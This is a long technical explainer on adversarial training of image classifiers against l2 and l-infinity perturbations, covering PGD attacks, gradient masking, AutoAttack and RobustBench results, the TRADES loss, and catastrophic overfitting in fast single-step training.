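# Adversarial training against l2 and l-infinity attacks: how it works, how it fails, and how it depends on the training data

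## Small perturbations, norm limits and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". It learns from labelled pictures and can correctly label more than nine in ten new pictures of the same kind. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, though it usually looks the same to a person. Adversarial training trains the classifier on such pictures. Anyone reporting the resulting robustness has to state the kind of change the attacker may make, its maximum size, and the attack used in the measurement.

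Attacks on trained classifiers are older than the current interest in neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers working on spam filters showed that a few changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, gave a general method that starts from a malicious file and follows the slope of the classifier's score towards "harmless" while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Also in 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples". An image that fooled one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different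 training images. The effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size, since random noise far larger than the adversarial changes still left 51% accuracy where the adversarial changes left 0%.

Someone who has the network can easily find that direction. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, varies with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A *white-box* attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights, runs the same computation for the pixel values and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack of this type, takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss. After each step it returns the picture to the permitted set, so the total change never exceeds the limit. Biggio and Roli also describe *gray-box* attackers,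 who typically know the kind of model but not its weights and train a substitute to attack, and *black-box* attackers, who can only query the model and read its answers. Research on adversarial training nearly always assumes a white-box attacker because that is the worst case.

### The two norms and the usual limits

Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and write δ for the list of changes an attacker makes, one number per pixel value. A norm turns that list into a single size:

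- the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

An l-infinity attack with perturbation limit ε can change every pixel value by up to ε. In an l2 attack, the limit applies to the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation, so the attack can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels by more.

Most experiments use a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same format with a hundred classes. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limits at 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l2) for both CIFAR datasets and at 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet. *Reliable Evaluation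 of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the usual l-infinity limit of 0.3 for MNIST.

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Usual l-infinity limit | Greatest l2 length at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |

The last column follows from the definitions. If all n pixel values move by ε, the l2 length is ε√n. For CIFAR-10 that is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5. But an l2 attacker can make some changes that the l-infinity limit forbids. With an l2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can put the entire change into one pixel value, moving it almost sixteen times as far as the l-infinity limit allows. The attacker could also move 254 values by 8/255 each, or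 all 3,072 by about 0.009. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a robustness figure for one norm does not carry over to the other.

Stored images have 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a change of 8/255 is eight levels. Croce and colleagues describe the customary limits as small enough that the true label should stay the same. The MNIST limit is much larger than the others, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read a digit after every pixel changes by a quarter of the range.

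### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and outputs "frog" if the sum is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Shifting one pixel value by 8/255 changes the sum by only about 0.0003.

An l-infinity attacker moves every pixel value by the full 8/255, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so all the contributions add up. The score shifts by ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. The best l2 attack changes each pixel value in proportion to its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the l2 length of the weights, or 0.5 × 0.01 × 55.4 ≈ 0.28. The l-infinity attack can therefore change the classification of an image with a score of +0.5, but the l2 attack can't. If the signs in the l-infinity attack are instead chosen at random, the contributions mostly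 cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth as much, even though each pixel value changes by the same amount. Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that random noise was much less effective than a deliberate attack.

The shift an attacker can cause grows with the dimension of the input. If ε and the size of the weights stay fixed, an image with four times as many pixel values lets an l-infinity attacker cause four times the shift and an l2 attacker twice the shift.

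Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because their components behave almost linearly. Designers choose such components because they make networks easier to train. The paper first tested the idea on a linear model, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations of size ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The next test attacked neural networks with the *fast gradient sign method*, which treats the network as linear and takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

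The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence for the explanation, but a later experiment complicates it. The networks are linear in pieces, like a surface made of flat facets, and the strict form of the explanation implies that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same facet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different facets, and that the path between them crosses more facets than a path in a random direction. So the networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random one. The adding-up argument can still hold, since a function can bend many times and still rise steadily, but it describes only a tendency of networks.

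### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap between measurement and truth

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and it is meaningful only for a stated norm and ε. A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. In the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their benchmark, a network with standard training (training on unaltered images only) has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

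Strictly, an image is robust only if no permitted change makes the classifier err. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable even for very small networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The images on which the attack succeeds are certainly not robust, but a better attack might also succeed on some of the others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can overestimate it.

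Certified methods prove that no change within ε can make the model misclassify a given image. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a loose one, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two bounds nearly met for one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, with 93.32% proven and 93.96% measured under attack.

The upper bound can be far too high when a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, a condition called *gradient masking*. The usual loss in PGD depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 79.67% under an improved form of PGD with this loss, but only 41.16% when the same search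 used a different loss. With ordinary PGD, dividing all the network's class scores by a constant removed much of the apparent robustness, even though this changes none of the network's decisions.

### How the rival defences fell

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proof, all from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. Some of these defenses contained a step with no usable gradient, some made random choices at test time, and some passed the image through a computation so long that gradients vanished or exploded.

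Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes only when the pixel value crosses a threshold, which makes ordinary gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged in the forward direction but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but good enough for the attack. On CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity limit of 0.031 (in effect 8/255), the defenders' own attack had left 50% accuracy, while the new one left 0%. A version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below what adversarial training reached alone. Against random defences, the attackers averaged the gradient over many draws.

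When tested on their own, four of the seven defenses fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and two more fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed in the other two papers, which both used forms of adversarial training. The stronger of these defenses was the PGD-based training of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

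Failure to break a defence is weaker evidence than a break, because a later attack may succeed. Still, the result has held up. Two years later, Croce and Hein used stronger attacks on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and measured 44.04% accuracy, three points below the originally reported figure.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, an attack without access to gradients may beat one that has it, or random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is flawed.

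### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Such checks depend on how carefully people run them, and those people are usually the ones proposing the defence. Even honestly reported results may not be comparable. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out that public libraries often contain rewritten attack code that nobody has validated against the original, and that papers enforce computing budgets inconsistently.

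Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choices out of the defender's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds:

1. PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stalled. The search then resumes from the best picture so far.
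2. The same search with a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by one, leaves the loss unchanged, so inflated scores cannot flatten its gradient.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the worst change within ε.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients at all.

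Combining the four attacks matters because each fails on some models. The first attack trailed the best of the four by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59, while the second never trailed by more than 12. On MNIST, however, Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, did best.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that required far more computation.

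RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of this work. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves and accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that had wrongly appeared robust in earlier tests, but they also exclude any designs of the same kinds that might really work.

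AutoAttack is itself an attack, so its results are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. One model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, then to 7.4% when the benchmark's maintainers restarted Square Attack thirty times. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. The RobustBench leaderboard also records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has obtained for each model. One entry near the top of its CIFAR-10 list has 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that uses Athalye and colleagues' gradient substitution.

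## How adversarial training works, step by step

Standard training searches for weights that keep the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training also minimises an average, but it counts each image at the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over images. The maximisation inside the brackets attacks one image with the weights fixed, and the minimisation outside trains the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues built their method on this objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trace such worst-case formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

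The objective does not depend on any particular attack. If the inner maximum for an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the classifier err, however the attacker searches for one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a maximum below ln 2 (about 0.69) is low enough, because the network then gives the correct class more than half of the probability for every permitted change. The exact maximum is infeasible to compute for a large network, so training instead uses the worst change that a fairly quick attack can find.

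### One training step

Training goes through the images in small batches. For each batch, the PGD version does the following:

1. Start each image at a random point of the permitted set. For an l-infinity limit, this means adding a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move the image a distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
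4. If the total change δ now exceeds the limit, project it back into the permitted set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The norm determines how steps 3 and 4 work. For l-infinity, the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Every pixel value moves by α, whether its gradient is large or small, and the clipping caps each one separately. For l2, the update is

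δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, and then, if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

The l2 attack divides the gradient by its length and multiplies the result by α. This gives a step of length α that changes the most influential pixels the most. The projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor, so their direction stays the same. In both l2 and l-infinity attacks, the software also keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

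The l-infinity update becomes the fast gradient sign method when it takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the l2 counterpart as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

The steps together must be long enough to cross most of the permitted set, or the result would depend too much on the random starting point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, so a pixel value could move 14 brightness levels within a range of 16. For l2 training on ImageNet, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) describes three steps of 2ε/3, which add up to the full diameter of the permitted ball. Mądry and colleagues argue that one random start per batch is enough because each image gets a new one in the next pass through the data.

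### An example with two pixels

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and an image has two pixel values, (0.6, 0.5), and the correct label +1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. The classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive, so it is right with a margin of 0.7. The attacker can perturb the image by at most 0.1.

The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient points along (−2, +1). An l-infinity attacker uses only the gradient's signs and changes the image by (−0.1, +0.1). The new image is (0.5, 0.6), and its margin is 0.40. An l2 attacker divides the gradient by its length, √5, and changes the image by about (−0.089, +0.045), which lowers the margin to about 0.48. As in the larger example earlier, the l-infinity drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 3 = 0.30), and the l2 drop is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights (0.1 × 2.24 ≈ 0.22). Because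 the classifier is linear, one step finds the worst change exactly, and the attacker doesn't need more.

Gradient descent then updates the weights. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), it adds a multiple of the training image to the weights, and the multiple is larger when the margin is smaller. At a learning rate of 1, a standard step on the original image changes the weights to about (2.20, −0.83), while an adversarial step on (0.5, 0.6) changes them to about (2.20, −0.76). Both steps raise the margin on the original image, to 0.90 and 0.94 respectively. But the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how much an l-infinity attacker can lower the margin, grows from 3 to 3.03 in the standard step and shrinks to 2.96 in the adversarial one. The margin under the worst l-infinity attack is now 0.60 after the standard step and 0.64 after the adversarial step, which is a small difference,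 but training takes many thousands of steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression in general, training on the worst l-infinity change amounts to minimising ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This resembles l1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. But the adversarial penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the margins are large enough, while the decay penalty remains however well the model does. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left a network stuck at more than 5% error on its training images.

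### From one step to many

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their attack needed a slow optimisation for every image. The single-step attack was fast enough to make this training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its altered version, and recomputed the alterations as the network changed. On MNIST, the error rate under the single-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with every pixel value randomly moved up or down by the same amount, ε, barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

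But the test used the same attack as the training, and a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples with perturbations of size 8/255, its accuracy was 95.1% against the single-step attack and 0.0% against PGD.

Between these two papers, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had split the single step into several smaller ones and clipped the result to the same limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) records that this produced better attacks. Mądry and colleagues added the random start, trained on the altered images alone, and reported two main results:

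- On MNIST, with 40 steps of 0.01 at a limit of 0.3, the network had 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 random starts per image.
- On CIFAR-10, with seven steps at 8/255, it had 87.3% clean accuracy and kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Network size also mattered. A narrower CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, very small MNIST networks gave every image the same label, although standard training of the same networks worked. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated boundary that a robust classifier usually needs, because it has to separate the whole boxes of permitted changes around the training images rather than just the images themselves.

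They also examined the robust MNIST network. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three set pixel values below some threshold to zero, so a small change to a black pixel didn't affect later layers. This thresholding is evidently not enough to make a network robust. When the researchers built such features in by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

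### Why anyone trusts PGD

PGD only climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and a network's loss has many peaks within the permitted set. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks were about as far apart as random points, but the loss was nearly the same at each, with no outliers. If that holds generally, it makes little difference which peak the attack finds. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that an isolated higher peak could exist.

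The conjecture has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of their network only slightly. It has held up less well on MNIST, where Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective attack.

The weight update raises a separate problem. Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, but once the weights change, the worst alteration changes as well. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which training can ignore this. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

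∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

So the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Intuitively, δ* already maximizes the loss, so adjusting it after a tiny change in the weights would barely increase the loss further.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss has kinks, because common components such as ReLU units are flat on one side of zero and sloped on the other. This matters little, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A bigger problem is that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues correctly argue that the update still lowers the loss against an attacker confined to the neighbourhood of the peak that PGD found, but it may not lower the loss at other peaks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a poor solution to the inner problem can even give a gradient of zero,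 in which case training cannot proceed.

A problem remains when several changes to the input are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. As a simple invented example, suppose changes A and B cause the same loss on a network with two weights, u and v. Near the current weights, the loss under A varies as u + 2v and the loss under B as u − 2v. A training step that uses only A lowers u by some small amount η and v by 2η. The loss under A falls by 5η, but the loss under B rises by 3η, so the larger of the two rises, however small the step. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses.

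Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that corrects for this. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says it approximates the steepest safe direction from a finite set of adversarial examples instead of one. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a very common design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests on experiments. The loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training, and the resulting networks have withstood stronger attacks than those used in training.

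### The TRADES loss

PGD training in this form never uses the unaltered images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss that does, called TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They first split the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the natural error is 12.7%, and the 20-step attack reveals a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

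TRADES has one term for each part. In the form given by *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), with the usual choices of loss, it is

L(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer within the limit, whether or not the answer was right, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

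Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term of the TRADES loss is then −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the divergence is about 0.226. The total loss is about 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5, and in the second case more than 90% of it comes from the divergence term. With β = 0, TRADES is the same as standard training. Raising β increases robustness but usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat.

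TRADES also changes the inner attack, which uses a few PGD steps to increase the divergence rather than the loss on the label. The attack can't start from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. RobustBench lists the TRADES network at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture. The networks may differ in more than the loss, so TRADES may not account for all of the nine-point gain in robust accuracy.

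### A modern recipe and what it costs

The network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for l-infinity attacks comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The inner attack is hardly different from the one used in 2017. Most of the changes are around it:

| | Mądry and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
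|---|---|---|
| Inner attack | 7 PGD steps of 2/255 | 10 PGD steps of 2/255 |
| Loss | cross-entropy on altered images | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic images |
| Network on RobustBench | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-94-16 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 44.04% | 73.71% |

The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. The recipe also averages the network's weights over training. The software keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, sets this copy to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the new weights. Averaging smooths out the jitter of individual updates, with about half of the average coming from the last 140.

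The synthetic images come from generative models, mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images that resemble the training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, a 2023 paper by Zekai Wang and colleagues, had already reported 70.69% robust accuracy using such images, without any photographs from outside the original dataset.

With ten attack steps, each weight update requires ten additional forward and backward passes through the network, or eleven in total. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one such training iteration takes nine times as much computation as a standard one. The multiple is probably nine rather than eleven because the attack's backward passes need gradients for the pixel values but not for the weights. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, a very large amount for images of 32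 by 32 pixels.

On ImageNet, the recipes rely less on additional images. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench used no additional training data. They use long training instead. Of the four robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), three were trained for 300 passes through the dataset, with the AdamW optimiser and strong random alterations of the images, such as crops and colour changes.

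### Where the records stand

When RobustBench models are ranked by the lowest robust accuracy recorded for each, the model from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and the model from Wang and colleagues ranks first against l2 attacks. MIMIR ranks first on ImageNet. It is based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

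| Benchmark | Leader | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bunzel reports higher figures, ranking the same models by their AutoAttack results alone. That ranking puts MeanSparse, which adds a filtering component to an adversarially trained network, first with 87.28% on CIFAR-10 for l2 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list the same two models at 84.33% and 58.92%, below the leaders. The lower figures are the ones to use because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

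Bunzel found in July 2026 that the most recent model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models. The US standards agency NIST is still revising its guidance, and its draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their mitigations (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks, the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench list rose from 44.04% for the 2017 method to 65.87% for a 2020 model, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The last of these models was trained with three more inner attack steps than the first, and the training set grew from 50,000 images to more than 300 million.

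## How training itself can break down

The inner attack takes so much computation that researchers have often tried using a single attack step, but Mądry and colleagues' single-step network had no robustness to PGD. Multi-step training avoids that failure but can lose robustness more slowly, late in a long run. In theory, alternating between attacks and weight updates may also never converge. All three problems can arise even when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

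### Training with a single attack step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that single-step training can work after all. Their inner attack starts at a random point in the permitted set, takes one step of 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient, and clips the result back into that set. Each weight update needs two forward and backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. They also used half-precision arithmetic and a short training run in which the learning rate rises and then falls, both borrowed from competitions in fast standard training.

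With these changes, a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after about 6 minutes on one graphics card. Seven-step PGD training with the same tricks took about 17 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original code, with a different network, needed almost 83 hours on the same hardware, so the faster attack accounts for only a small part of the time saved.

Evaluating with PGD can overestimate robustness, so Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

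The method is fragile, however. When the attack started from the clean image instead of a random point, the CIFAR-10 network ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. A random start with a step of 2ε also ended at 0.00% under PGD, while a step of 1.25ε gave 46.06%. In the failed runs, the network was fairly robust for a while, then lost nearly all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images), though it still resisted the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. Stopping the clean-start run before the collapse gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

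### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that training breaks down because the training examples lack variety. A single step from the clean image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, and a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change pushed out to +ε or −ε. The resulting networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so varying the size of the changes isn't necessary.

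Their own explanation starts with the single step, which finds the worst change only if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted set, as it was for the linear classifier with two pixels. To measure how much the gradient varies, they used *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. An alignment of 1 means that the loss is linear in that region, and an alignment near 0 means that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

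In a single-step run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. After such a collapse, the inner attack no longer finds harmful changes, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

The random start may help only by making the total change shorter. Pixel values that start partway to the limit often move back across their original values. With a step of 1.25ε, the typical l2 length of the change is about 0.89 times the maximum of ε√n, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this is the only benefit, a shorter step without a random start should work about as well. With early stopping, a plain step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% with the random start,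 while a plain step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion induced the collapse in a tiny network, with a single layer of four filters, to see what changes inside it. One filter became a type of edge detector known to amplify pixel-level noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in wide single-layer networks with random initial weights, which helps explain why single-step training always starts well. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

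### GradAlign, and how the collapse depends on ε and the data

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on poor alignment to the single-step training loss:

λ · E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is random noise between −ε and ε in every pixel value. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. On CIFAR-10, the weight λ was 0.2 at a limit of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as plain single-step training.

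Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. The table gives robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

| Inner attack in training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
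| One step, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| Two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| Two steps with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
| Ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every column, but ten-step training was still more robust, by ten points on SVHN at 8/255. At 8/255, adding a second attack step was also a better choice than GradAlign, because it gave slightly more robustness and needs only about one and a half times the computation of single-step training. GradAlign is more useful at large perturbation limits, where even two-step training collapses in some runs.

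The perturbation size at which training collapses depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, plain single-step training worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, the methods performed alike only up to 4/255. On ImageNet, none of the single-step methods collapsed at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, robust accuracy fell to 0.1% with the random start but was 20.6% with plain single-step training, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion left the reversal for later work.

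### Newer remedies and newer explanations

Many remedies have followed. *SORA* (2026) sorts them by strategy, including added noise, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods on the same small network, with 100 epochs, three runs each and no additional data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, with AutoAttack at the end:

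| Method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM (one step, wider noise) | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT (one step, penalty on changed outputs) | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

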